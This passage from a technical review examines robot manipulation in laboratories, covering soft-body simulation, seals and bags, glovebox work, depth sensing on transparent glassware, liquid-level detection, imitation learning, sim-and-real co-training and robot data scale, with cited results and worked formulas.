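$$P = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{4L^2}$$

where $I$ depends on the tube's cross-section. The 8 mm tube described above buckles at about 0.8 newtons if the gripper holds it 40 mm from the end, and at about 3.2 newtons if it holds it 20 mm from the end. A robot that can route a tube perfectly may therefore still fail to attach it because it gripped the tube too far back.

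### Scoring robots in a soft-body simulation

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, used simulation to evaluate policies trained only on real demonstrations. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, blurred, coloured blobs fitted to photographs, and can render it realistically from new viewpoints. The team scanned the robot and its surroundings with a phone. To model how the soft objects move, they recorded a person handling each one and fitted a mass-spring model to the recording, with a separate stiffness for every spring. The model of a plush toy had 3,095 points.

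In one task, the robot packed the toy into a small box with no limbs sticking out. In another, it lifted a rope and threaded it through a clip. The researchers tested four types of policy, saving versions (checkpoints) at several stages of training. They ran each checkpoint through 20 real attempts at toy packing or 27 at rope routing, and the same number in simulation from matching starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.944 for toy packing and 0.901 for rope routing, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few attempts, each success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

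The correlation fell when either the movement or the appearance of the objects was simulated less accurately. Giving every spring the same stiffness lowered it to 0.694 for the toy and 0.832 for the rope. Leaving out a correction that matched the rendered colours to the robot's cameras lowered it to 0.805 for the toy and 0.714 for the rope.

The team also replayed the commands from real attempts in the simulator, which removes any effect of the rendered images on the policy. The table includes a third task, pushing a rigid T-shaped block to a target.

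| Task | Simulated successes | Real successes | Attempts with different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope routing | 304 of 405 (75%) | 300 of 405 (74%) | 52 (13%) |
| Toy packing | 143 of 300 (48%) | 131 of 300 (44%) | 62 (21%) |
| Pushing a rigid block | 64 of 192 (33%) | 80 of 192 (42%) | 18 (9%) |

The rope totals are almost equal partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For the toy, the simulator gave the wrong outcome in about one in five attempts. It therefore estimates a policy's overall success rate much better than it predicts whether a particular attempt will work.

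In Isaac Lab, Zhang and colleagues modelled the rope as a chain of links and got a correlation of only 0.237, and they could not simulate the toy stably. Tao and colleagues had used the same kind of chain, on the same physics engine, to train a policy that worked. Their policy was trained on many rope positions and kept correcting its movements, so it could tolerate an inaccurate rope model. But a simulator used for scoring has to get the outcome right, and here it also had to produce realistic images. A laboratory that wanted reliable scores for its own tubing would probably have to record each type of tube and fit a model to it.

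### Plate seals and sample bags

Recent policies trained in simulation handle fabric well. *SimWeaver* (2026) trained one policy per task on 200 simulated demonstrations and ran each on a real two-armed robot 23 times without further training. The robot folded a T-shirt in 91% of trials, flattened a wrinkled one in 83%, spread out draped silk in 96% and grasped thin silk in 100%.

Peeling the adhesive seal off a plate of samples is a different problem, because none of these tasks involves glue. For a film that doesn't stretch, the force needed to peel a strip of width $w$ at an angle $\theta$ is

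$$F = \frac{wG}{1 - \cos\theta}$$

where $G$ is the energy needed to separate each unit of area. Suppose the seal is 85 mm wide and $G$ is 100 joules per square metre. Peeling straight up takes 8.5 newtons, and peeling at 45° takes 29. A filled plate may weigh only 1.5 newtons, so the robot has to clamp it down, and a sudden release could splash liquid between wells. A simulator would need a model of the adhesive to predict any of this, and success at folding shirts says little about it.

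Hospital packaging is closer to the laboratory task. *A gripper for flap separation and opening of sealed bags* (2026) describes a gripper for the sterile bags that nurses open before surgery, 100 to 240 per shift. The robot has to separate two flaps and pull them apart without touching the inside, and the bags vary in size, material and type of seal. The developers built prototypes and tested them on real bags instead of relying on simulation.

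Some earlier work on ordinary bags also relied on real robots. *AutoBag* (2022) trained a two-armed robot to open thin plastic bags and put objects in them, and reported that large differences in appearance and movement still hindered transfer from simulation. *Learning to bag with a simulation-free reinforcement learning framework for robots* (2023) trained on real fabric bags. *Bag All You Need* (2022) used a simulated bag and a real robot, and made the task easier by starting with the bag's mouth open and facing up.

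Transfer from simulation now works fairly well for at least one task with a plastic bag. In *SimWeaver*, the robot put a snack into a plastic bag and lifted it in 20 of 23 trials, consistent with a true success rate of about 68% to 95%. Opening a flat sample bag also requires separating two thin walls that cling together. The estimate for this task is based on household and hospital bags, and a laboratory should expect a lower success rate until someone tests it.

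### Glovebox gloves

A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall that let a person handle the contents without breaking the seal. A robot that uses these gloves has to work inside a thick, wrinkling layer that resists its movements and hides its fingertips. It also has to push against the gas in the box. If an arm pushes 1 litre of glove into a sealed 500-litre box, the pressure rises by about 200 pascals unless a valve releases gas. The added pressure pushes back on a 20 cm glove port with about 6 newtons. *An assembly line for the construction of ultra-pure detectors* (2014) reports that operators' movements strongly affected the pressure in its small gloveboxes, and that the size of the gloves limited how far people could reach.

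The robotics evidence comes mostly from nuclear work. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) describes two arrangements. A robot in a protective sleeve can enter a box through an existing port, or engineers can build a new box with the robots inside. A sharp object can pierce the sleeve and break containment, and small or clouded windows make it hard for people and cameras to see. The paper gives no success rates for either arrangement.

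Simulation has contributed little so far. *Using Contact to Increase Robot Performance for Glovebox D&D Tasks* (2018) planned how a humanoid robot could brace itself while moving heavy objects in a glovebox, but tested the plans only in a simplified simulation with two-dimensional arms. Putting the arms inside the box avoids the gloves. *Augmented Reality Remote Operation of Dual Arm Manipulators in Hot Boxes* (2023) does this with arms controlled by a person. In *Dual-Arm Telerobotic Platform for Robotic Hotbox Operations for Nuclear Waste Disposition* (2024), an operator used two remote arms to move a sample bottle and close its lid, in a trial without radiation. These results show that remote arms can do some glovebox tasks, but they don't show that a robot can do them on its own or through gloves.

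### Replacing the soft part

*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still lists more reliable handling of deformable objects as a goal for future research. Laboratories that need reliability now can often change their equipment so that the robot doesn't have to handle soft parts. Screw caps can replace film stretched over a tube, quick connectors can replace bare tubing ends, and dedicated machines can apply and remove plate seals.

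The robot then handles a rigid object, which is a task simulation-trained policies do well. In *IndustReal* (2023), such policies picked up electrical connectors and plugged them in on every real trial, though they completed only 80% of peg insertions. *Industrial Cabling in Constrained Environments* (2024) describes robot fingers shaped to grip the rigid connector at the end of a cable, so that the connector always sits in the same place relative to the gripper. One type of connector fit loosely enough that the robot could just move to a programmed position.

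Laboratories already use some of these parts. The glovebox in *Precise Measurement and Control of Radon Progeny on Detector Surfaces* (2026) has quick-connect valves on its gas ports. A robot using such a connector only has to line up two rigid parts, although someone must first attach the connector to the tubing.

These designs make a laboratory less flexible. A quick connector fits only its counterpart, so every pump, bottle and reactor the robot might connect needs a matching one that withstands the chemicals. A plate sealer accepts only certain plates and films. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) goes further, using purpose-built mechanisms and no camera or force sensor to insert a row of terminals joined by a flexible ribbon. The prototype works for one kind of cable, and a different product would probably need new mechanisms.

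A rigid replacement can also be difficult to handle. *Four-Axis Adaptive Fingers Hand for Object Insertion* (2024) describes putting lids on well plates and Petri dishes as demanding, with little room for error. A loose lid also lets more liquid evaporate than an adhesive seal. A laboratory can't always choose its packaging, and if samples arrive in sealed bags, either a person still has to open them or a robot has to learn how.

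## Seeing transparent glassware and liquid levels

A beaker keeps its shape when a robot grips it, so it is easier to model than tubing or film. But the robot first has to find the beaker, and depth cameras often fail on glass. Simulation has helped with this problem because a computer can calculate how light passes through glass much more reliably than how a liquid clings to it.

### What a depth camera measures on glass

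A common type of depth camera projects an infrared pattern onto the scene and views it through two lenses. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, a spot that shifts by $d$ pixels between the two images is at a distance

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

With $f = 600$ and $B = 5$ cm, a spot 50 cm away shifts by 60 pixels. Suppose the spot is on a beaker's wall, 5 cm above the table, and the camera looks down at it at 45°. Glass lets much of the pattern through, and if we ignore refraction, that light travels another 7 cm to the table. The shift falls to about 53 pixels, so the camera measures the distance to the table instead of the beaker. The glass can also bend the light differently on its way to each lens, which produces a false surface. If a bright reflection hides the pattern, the camera can't measure a distance.

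*MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in TransCG, a large set of real images of transparent objects. The cameras gave no reading for 19% of the pixels on the objects, and the remaining readings were off by an average of 32 mm. Wrong readings cause more trouble than missing ones because they look like valid surfaces. Two methods that fill gaps by spreading nearby readings, both designed for opaque scenes, left almost all of the wrong readings uncorrected.

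### Training on rendered glass

Sajjan, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *ClearGrasp*, trained networks on computer-generated images to correct the depth of transparent objects. Their method has four steps:

1. A network marks the pixels that show a transparent object, and the program deletes the camera's depth readings there.
2. A second network uses the colour image to estimate which way the surface faces at each pixel.
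3. A third network finds the edges where depth jumps and the edges where the object touches something else.
4. An optimizer fills in the deleted depth.

The optimizer minimizes

$$E = 1000\,E_{\text{camera}} + 0.001\,E_{\text{smooth}} + b\,E_{\text{slope}}$$

Here $E_{\text{camera}}$ is the disagreement with the remaining camera readings, $E_{\text{smooth}}$ is the difference in depth between neighbouring pixels, and $E_{\text{slope}}$ is the disagreement with the estimated surface directions. The factor $b$ reduces the last term at edges where depth jumps. Because the first weight is so large, the result stays very close to the readings around the object and takes its shape from the surface directions.

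Highlights and distortions in glass show a surface's curvature more clearly than its distance. Sajjan and colleagues trained a network on the same images to predict distance directly, and its average error was 259 mm, compared with 27 mm for the full method.

The team made its training images by ray tracing, which follows the path of light through a scene. At each surface, the light bends according to Snell's law, $n_1 \sin\theta_1 = n_2 \sin\theta_2$. For example, light that meets glass at 45° continues at 28° if the glass has a refractive index of 1.5. The refractive index of ordinary glass varies little and is easy to look up, unlike the friction of a damp vial. A small error in the index also doesn't build up over time, whereas an error in simulated motion can.

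Rendering also provides labels that people can't easily make. A person can outline a beaker in a photograph but can't mark its depth at every pixel, whereas the renderer already has the exact position and slope of every surface. To label 286 real images, Sajjan and colleagues had to replace each object with a spray-painted copy, line it up with the original on a screen, and photograph the scene again.

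ClearGrasp used more than 50,000 rendered images, randomized across 33 lighting environments and 65 table textures. Its networks took only the colour image as input, so the simulation didn't need to reproduce the depth camera's errors.

For objects from the training set, the average depth error was 33 mm on rendered images and 29 mm on real ones, so overall accuracy transferred well. Finer detail transferred less well, as the average error in surface direction rose from 15.6° to 21.9°. That was still lower than the 43.9° error of a network trained only on real photographs of rooms, which had no usable depth for transparent objects.

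The corrected depth helped a real robot pick from piles of three to five transparent objects. Over 50 attempts with each method, its success rate rose from 12% to 72% with a two-jaw gripper and from 64% to 86% with suction.

### Current results on real glassware

Researchers have since collected large sets of real images with depth labels, so they no longer rely entirely on rendered ones. Fu and colleagues trained their network on 34,191 real images from TransCG. The network starts with a rough depth estimate and refines it over eight rounds by comparing possible depths. For a surface estimated to be 50 cm away, the widest search covers 10 cm to 2 m in steps of about 10 cm near the estimate, and the narrowest covers 45 to 56 cm in steps of about 4 mm. The network uses the camera's depth readings but allows for the possibility that they are wrong.

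The table compares its average error with that of ReMake, another recent method. Both had trained on TransCG but not on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Test images | ReMake | MIR-Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCG | 23,524 | 8.0 mm | 6.8 mm |
| TODD | 4,339 | 37.2 mm | 32.9 mm |
| HouseCat6D | 2,929 | 40.2 mm | 36.4 mm |
| TRansPose | 32,734 | 77.9 mm | 72.6 mm |
| ClearPose | 132,598 | 309.1 mm | 122.3 mm |

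Errors on unfamiliar datasets were about 5 to 18 times as large as on TransCG, even though all the images were real. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a network trained on real glass will work with its own cameras and vessels. If a gripper opens to 85 mm around a 70 mm beaker, it has 7.5 mm of clearance on each side. The fingers would just clear the beaker with a sideways error of 6.8 mm, but one of them would hit the glass with an error of 33 mm.

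Training on a laboratory's own glassware helps. In *TransGraspNet*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a network trained on ClearGrasp's images and trained it further on 200 scenes of laboratory vessels. They obtained the true depth by giving the vessels an opaque coating. The root-mean-square depth error was 18.1 mm, compared with 25.4 mm for the network they built on.

Their system also chose grasps near the vessel's centre that would keep it upright. In tests, a robot arm had to lift each object 30 cm, hold it for three seconds, carry it 20 cm and set it down without tipping it. The arm succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts in simple scenes and 43 of 50 in cluttered ones. Some objects were opaque, so the success rate for glass alone may be somewhat lower. The arm also carried a half-full flask and a half-full bottle at 0.5 metres per second without spilling.

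An 18 mm error is compatible with these results, probably because a tall vessel can be gripped at many heights and the closing jaws pull it towards the middle. Putting a tube into an inlet with 5 mm of clearance would need much better accuracy or further correction during the movement. Better depth data also helps robot hands with several fingers. *DCIRNet* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported a 44% improvement in grasp success on transparent and reflective objects.

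If the laboratory has a 3D model of each vessel, the robot can look for that shape instead of reconstructing it. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a beaker placed at arbitrary positions on a hotplate. The robot picked up the beaker and placed it correctly in 9 of 12 trials, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. Errors in the estimated position, errors in camera calibration, and size differences between the real and simulated objects all contributed to the failures.

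Neural scene reconstruction can supply some of the missing 3D models. A neural radiance field is a network that learns the colour and density at each point in a scene from images taken at many angles. Darvish and colleagues used one to build a virtual laboratory instrument from a video, but a person still had to enter its mass and friction. Glass is harder to reconstruct than an opaque instrument because the basic method assumes that light travels in straight lines.

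### Crowded, nested and wet glassware

Clutter lowered the success rate in Hu and colleagues' trials from 96% to 86%. In a crowded rack, one tube's edges are visible through another, and the network may assign them to the wrong tube. Sajjan and colleagues' method also failed when other objects hid where a bottle touched the table, because it could then no longer infer the bottle's depth from the reliable readings around it.

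Most depth images store one distance per pixel, so they can't show both the outer wall of a beaker and a second beaker nested inside it. Fu and colleagues mention newer methods that predict several surfaces along each line of sight. Nesting also dims the view, because each surface between air and glass reflects about 4% of light that hits it head-on. About 85% of the light gets through the four surfaces of an empty beaker, and about 72% gets through the eight surfaces of two nested ones.

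Researchers have tested scratched and wet glassware much less. Scratches scatter light, which may help a depth camera detect the glass, but they also hide the contents. Water drops act as small lenses that move and merge. A renderer can include both if someone models them, but a network trained on clean, smooth glass has no examples of either to learn from.

Even for clean glass, ClearGrasp's training images were flawed because the rendering software did not accurately reproduce caustics, the bright patches that form where glass focuses light. Under strong directional light, the network mistook the shadows of transparent objects for more objects. Better rendering could correct this, but it can't recover information missing from the image. Fu and colleagues note that a clear object against a plain background may have almost no visible edges, so even a person couldn't determine its exact shape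 from one image. They suggest combining views taken as the arm moves, since reflections shift and hidden sides come into view.

### Finding the liquid's surface

Water in a clean glass vessel curves upward at the wall to form a meniscus. In a wide vessel it can climb

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{\rho g}} \approx 3.8 \text{ mm}$$

above the flat surface, so a camera may detect an edge nearly 4 mm too high. Guidance from NIST (2019), the US national measurement institute, is to read the lowest point of the meniscus and to place something dark just below it to make it stand out.

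Refraction makes the bottom of a beaker holding 40 mm of water appear about 10 mm higher when viewed from above. A colourless liquid may be visible only through distortions like this, which change with the background. Labels can hide the liquid's surface, and condensation can blur it or leave a line of droplets that can be mistaken for it.

One remedy is to train a segmentation network, which outlines objects in an image, on laboratory photographs. In *Phase-Interface Instance Segmentation as a Visual Sensor for Laboratory Process Monitoring*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,668 images covering 23 types of glassware. Their network learned to outline the vessels and the boundaries between gases, liquids and solids.

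On a scale of 0 to 100, the network's outlines of boundaries between gas and liquid scored 78.6 when a rough overlap with the human label was enough, but 51.1 when averaged over stricter requirements. The network often found the surface without outlining it precisely. In a separate test that also required it to identify the vessel, the stricter score was 71.5 for round-bottom flasks and 26.6 for volumetric flasks. A volumetric flask's narrow neck concentrates reflections and leaves only a few pixels for the surface, yet chemists use this flask when they need an exact volume.

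The boundary between two colourless liquids is nearly impossible to find reliably in a single ordinary image. Li and colleagues recommend backlighting, polarized light, more viewpoints, tracking over time or another kind of sensor.

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much colour matters when detecting liquid with a camera. The researchers aimed a webcam at an inexpensive pipetting robot and made the robot leave liquid in the tip. A simple detector screened the images and passed suspicious ones to Claude Opus 4.7, a since-superseded language model that accepts images. The system caught the fault in three of five runs with red dye, three of five with yellow and none of five with water. When the language model checked every sample, it caught all ten faults with dye and one of five with water.

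General-purpose models of this kind have also had trouble reading scales. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), the best model read 30% of real measuring instruments correctly. The models usually identified the units but confused neighbouring marks. Newer models may do much better. *Vision-Language Models as Universal Closed-Loop Sensors for Laboratory Instruments* describes using one to read a pipette's display while setting its volume, but mentions liquid levels and menisci only as possible extensions.

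### From level to volume

The volume error caused by a misread level depends on the width of the vessel. If its inner diameter is $D$, an error $\Delta h$ in the level gives

$$\Delta V = \frac{\pi D^2}{4}\,\Delta h$$

A 1 mm error in the liquid level changes the volume estimate by about 3.4 mL in a beaker 66 mm wide, 0.6 mL in a measuring cylinder 28 mm wide, and 0.1 mL in a flask neck 12 mm wide. Mistaking the top of the meniscus for the flat surface in that beaker would add about 13 mL to the estimate.

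Schober and colleagues, whose robot poured cell culture medium, also built a system to estimate liquid volume from one photograph. Its first network finds the vessel and the liquid and estimates their depth. It learned depth from about 14,500 rendered images, because the real photographs used alongside them had no depth labels. A second network estimates the volume from that output. For this step, the team photographed 12 kinds of container holding 3 to 600 mL and weighed the contents, producing 5,451 labelled images.

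The root-mean-square error on test images was 37.9 mL, or 17.8 mL when the network also received the vessel's capacity. When the network used only outlines, without depth, the error was 53.9 mL. Schober and colleagues also cite a system that combined a camera with a touch sensor on the gripper and had an error of 2 mL for volumes of 40 to 80 mL. In *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025), a camera measured how full a container was to within about 1% under easier conditions, with dyed water and a clear container.

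An error of tens of millilitres is tolerable when topping up a water bath, but usually not when preparing a solution. Schober and colleagues' volume estimates were off by an average of 9.4% even when the vessel's capacity was known. By contrast, the $1,400 pipetting machine described in *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling* (Ayeche, Sid and colleagues, 2026) delivered an average volume within 2% of the target for 0.2 to 1 mL.

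A titration, in which a chemist adds a base until it neutralizes an acid, requires even more accurate volumes. *AgentChemist* (2026) reports that the pH in its robot's titrations was extremely sensitive to volume between 23 and 27 mL. In an ideal titration of 25 mL of 0.1 M hydrochloric acid with sodium hydroxide of the same concentration, the pH is about 4 after 24.95 mL and about 10 after 25.05 mL. An error of 0.1 mL, about two drops, can therefore overshoot the endpoint.

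A camera can still control a process well if it only has to detect a change. *Automated Liquid-Level Monitoring and Control using Computer Vision* describes an early laboratory system that controlled liquid levels during crystallization, filtration and distillation. Holding a level steady doesn't require knowing the exact volume, and a constant reading error largely cancels out. HeinSight 4.0, described in *Closed-Loop* (2025), also tracks cloudiness, colour and undissolved solids, and uses these readings to trigger actions such as stirring.

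For measuring exact amounts, adding another type of sensor is often better than improving the camera. Schober and colleagues labelled their images using a balance accurate to 0.5 mL, which works equally well with colourless liquids and bottles that have labels. Setty and colleagues note that pipetting machines costing $100,000 to $300,000 detect liquid through pressure or electrical capacitance. In *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry*, Kichler, Bagon and Sheinin (2025) remotely estimated the liquid level in sealed opaque containers from tiny vibrations on the containers' surfaces. They tested everyday containers, so a laboratory would need to check the method on its own bottles.

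## Human demonstrations as an alternative to simulation

An engineer can avoid simulating wet glass and soft tubing by recording a person doing the task and training a policy to copy the recording, which roboticists call imitation learning. Because the person handles real objects, the recordings include the effects of friction, bending and dripping, even where nobody knows how to model them.

### Three ways to record a person

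In teleoperation, a person drives the robot, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms follow. Software records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The simplest training method, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the person's recorded actions more probable:

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta; \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(o,a)\in\mathcal{D}} -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

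Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs, each with an observation $o$ and the action $a$ that the person took.

Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that recordings of a person operating a robot closely match what the robot can do, because they were made on the same robot. But they are expensive, since each one ties up a robot and an operator. Operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

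A person can record demonstrations without the robot by using a hand-held copy of its gripper while sensors track the gripper's motion. This is faster and lets the person feel the contact, but a human arm can make movements that the robot's arm can't follow. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) describes a device of this kind for teaching a robot to put a pipette into a vial with a 20 mm opening.

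Video of bare hands is the cheapest kind of demonstration to collect, but it contains no forces and no robot commands. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) combined human videos with a fixed number of robot demonstrations and tested four training methods in simulated copies of real scenes. The videos helped with putting a mug on a plate and stacking bowls, but often made the robot worse at fitting a ring over a peg. The best method placed the mug in 82% of attempts and fitted the ring in 34.5%, while the other three fitted the ring in 2% to 8%. Robots therefore seem to learn where to move things from video better than they learn the last few millimetres of a tight fit, which many laboratory tasks depend on.

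### Errors that no demonstrator made

A skilled person rarely lets a tube drift out of line with its rack, so recorded demonstrations contain few examples of how to correct the misalignment. When a policy trained on them makes a small error, it may reach a position that no demonstrator visited. Its next action is then partly extrapolation and can take it further from the demonstrated positions.

Suppose a task lasts 22 seconds and the policy acts 50 times a second, so it takes 1,100 steps. If each step has a probability $\varepsilon$ of an error the policy can't recover from, the policy finishes the task without such an error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{1100}$. That is 90% for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ but only 33% for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

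Engineers reduce the problem by varying the starting positions, or by having a person take over when the robot drifts and adding the correction to the training data. More flawless demonstrations may not help. In a task that required putting several blocks into a box, Xiao and colleagues found that some methods stopped improving with additional human videos, probably because errors accumulated.

Demonstrations also can't supply information that the robot's sensors don't record, such as the amount already poured in the coffee-pot experiments described earlier.

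### Demonstrations at the laboratory bench

The two-armed robot that Suzuki and colleagues taught to scoop powder also learned to scrub the inside of a test tube with a brush, and to pick tubes from a cluttered tray and put them in a rack. Operators took about eight hours to record 500 demonstrations of scrubbing and 400 each of scooping and racking. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 scrubbing trials and 9 of 10 racking trials. Including the powder trials, it succeeded in 26 of 30, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 70% to 95%. As with powder scooping, replaying a recorded motion never worked for scrubbing or racking.

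Most racking failures came from a slight misalignment between the tube and the rack. In the scrubbing failures, the brush missed the tube or the robot stopped too early. The policy could recover from at least some disturbances. When someone turned the tube in the gripper during a run, the robot realigned the brush and continued.

The network has fewer than 500 million parameters and runs on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, so a laboratory would not need a large computer. Its design mattered, since two other networks of similar size, trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in only 6 and 11 of 30 trials. The wording of the training instruction mattered too. The robot scrubbed successfully in 2 of 10 trials when the instruction was "brush the tube", and in 8 of 10 when it also specified which hand should hold the tube and which the brush.

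*BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers whole procedures that use pipettes, tubes, a capping machine and an incubator. Its two-armed robot acquired 25 skills. Some use a vision-language-action model, some adapt a recorded demonstration to the objects' current positions, and some send commands to an instrument. In 50 trials of each skill, success rates ranged from 84% to 100%, and 17 skills never failed. The robot drew liquid into a pipette successfully in every trial, compared with 40% to 58% of trials for three other methods.

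Complete procedures were less reliable. Preparing a plate and loading it into an incubator took 20 steps and succeeded in 54% of 50 runs. Washing a plate took 31 steps and succeeded in 40%. If failures are independent, both rates imply an average success rate of about 97% per step. Letting the robot retry steps or restore the right conditions raised the rates to 66% and 58%. Washing a plate reused 17 skills unchanged, so each new procedure may take less teaching as a laboratory's collection of skills grows.

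That saving depends on keeping the same robot and bench. In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on 25 demonstrations of removing a bottle cap in one laboratory. The model succeeded there but failed in a second laboratory, where the gripper, lighting, bench colour, cameras and equipment positions all differed. Because these changed together, the test doesn't show which change caused the failure. A laboratory that adopts a policy trained elsewhere should expect to record at least some demonstrations of its own.

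A laboratory can also make the task easier to demonstrate. *Robotic System for Chemical Experiment Automation with Dual Demonstration* (2025) describes a robot that people teach by demonstrating both the movements of its gripper and the operation of jigs (fixtures that hold the equipment). Like quick connectors for tubing, jigs make the system more reliable but less flexible.

### Training on real and simulated data together

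Engineers don't have to choose between demonstrations and simulation. In co-training, a policy learns from both at once:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\, L(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{sim}}) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{real}})$$

The co-training ratio $\alpha$ is the share of training examples drawn from simulation. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested co-training on six real tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, using 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. Software generated thousands of simulated demonstrations by adapting a small number of human ones to new object positions.

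Average success rose from 45.3% with real data alone to 83.2% with both. Part of this gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, which went from 10% to 100%. Over the other five tasks, the average rose from 52% to 80%.

The simulated scenes only had to resemble the real ones, but details such as the camera viewpoint mattered. In a task where the humanoid moved a cup, success fell from 95% to 70% when the simulated and real viewpoints differed. The best ratio for that task was 99% simulated data. An even split of simulated and real data did worse, and going above 99% reduced success to as low as 60%.

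Most of the tasks involved picking up and putting down objects, and the pouring task used a ping-pong ball instead of a liquid. Maddukuri and colleagues left precise insertion for future work and warned that liquids and deformable objects would be difficult because the simulated part of the data would be inaccurate. Their result is therefore encouraging for moving racks and bottles, but provides little evidence about pipetting or attaching tubing.

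Other experiments found that simulated data helps. In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), a robot hand succeeded in 32% of trials after training on simulated data, 54% after real data and 71.3% after both. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), extra simulated data raised one model's success on a hard task from 50% to 70%, but another model stayed at 0% on the two hardest tasks whatever the mix of real and simulated data. *Pipette* (2026) applies a similar approach to biomedical robots, replaying a limited number of human demonstrations in simulation under varied conditions.

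Adding real data can also make a policy worse. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to do three household tasks, such as walking to a table and putting a banana in a basket. It completed 46.7% of its attempts when trained on 100 real demonstrations per task, 66.7% when trained on 800 simulated demonstrations, and 53.3% when trained on both.

The team traced at least part of the problem to the images. In a smaller test, they combined 25 real demonstrations from one part of the table with 25 simulated ones from another, and the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. They then replayed the simulated motions on the real robot to replace the rendered images with real ones. With the same recorded actions, the robot succeeded in all 10 attempts. The simulated movements were good enough for a banana, which tolerates an inexact grasp, but a tube in a tight rack might also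 reveal errors in the movements.

### How much data robots need

Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time held about one year of robot data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, a robot dataset of similar size to the vision-language model's training data would take about 100,000 years to collect.

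Goldberg doubts that simulation or internet video can supply the missing training data, because simulated contact is too inaccurate for manipulation and software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video. Goldberg would instead combine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while doing it. Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company that Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years this way.

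Others think that existing methods can supply enough data. The roboticists Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data-driven approaches in a debate that Goldberg moderated (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*). The robotics company Generalist titled one section of *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of real manipulation data by then, and more than 500,000 by April 2026.

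According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, the model's initial training, called pretraining, used data from people wearing low-cost recording devices and no robot data. With about an hour of robot data for each new task, the model then reached a 99% success rate on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones, while models without the pretraining averaged 19%. A successor, described in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, averaged 59% on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of each, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task.

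Several other companies now have large datasets. NVIDIA has a million hours of human recordings and released 100,000 of them in November, according to O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026). Xiaomi (2026) trained a model mainly on recordings from hand-held grippers. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures for the robot models π0 and GR00T N1.7.

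| Training data | Hours | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Over 10,000 | 1 | Robots |
| GR00T N1.7 | About 40,000 | 5 | Real demonstrations, human video and simulation |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 107,000 | 12 | Hand-held grippers, with 7,200 hours from robots |
| Ambi Robotics | About 193,000 | 22 | Parcel-sorting robots at work |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | 57 | People with wearable devices |
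| NVIDIA's full collection | 1,000,000 | 114 | Human video with head and hand tracking |
| Goldberg's estimate for vision-language models | About 880 million | 100,000 | Text and images |

Goldberg is right that teleoperation alone won't produce as much data as language models use. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Beijing centre that has more than 150 robots and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data. Recording eight hours a day each, 150 robots would collect 500,000 hours in about 14 months, but they would need 2,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

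However, nobody has shown that robots need as much data as language models do. GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate on several tasks with less than a thousandth of that amount. Wearable devices and hand-held grippers also track the hands directly, which avoids some of the difficulty of extracting movements from internet video. These results weaken the claim that useful robots must wait for a vastly larger dataset. However, Generalist has a commercial interest in showing that they need not wait, and Goldberg has one in conventional engineering.

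These results leave open whether the same approach will work for laboratory tasks. Generalist collected its data in places like homes, warehouses and factories, and reports that some tasks have not reached 99%. O'Shei notes that human video doesn't capture joint torques or touch, which a robot would need to judge how hard to press a tube onto a fitting. For a laboratory, the most useful figure is probably the recording time for each new task. Suzuki and colleagues needed nearly three hours per task without pretraining on robot movements. Needing only an hour, with a higher success rate, would be a clear improvement if the result also held for glassware.

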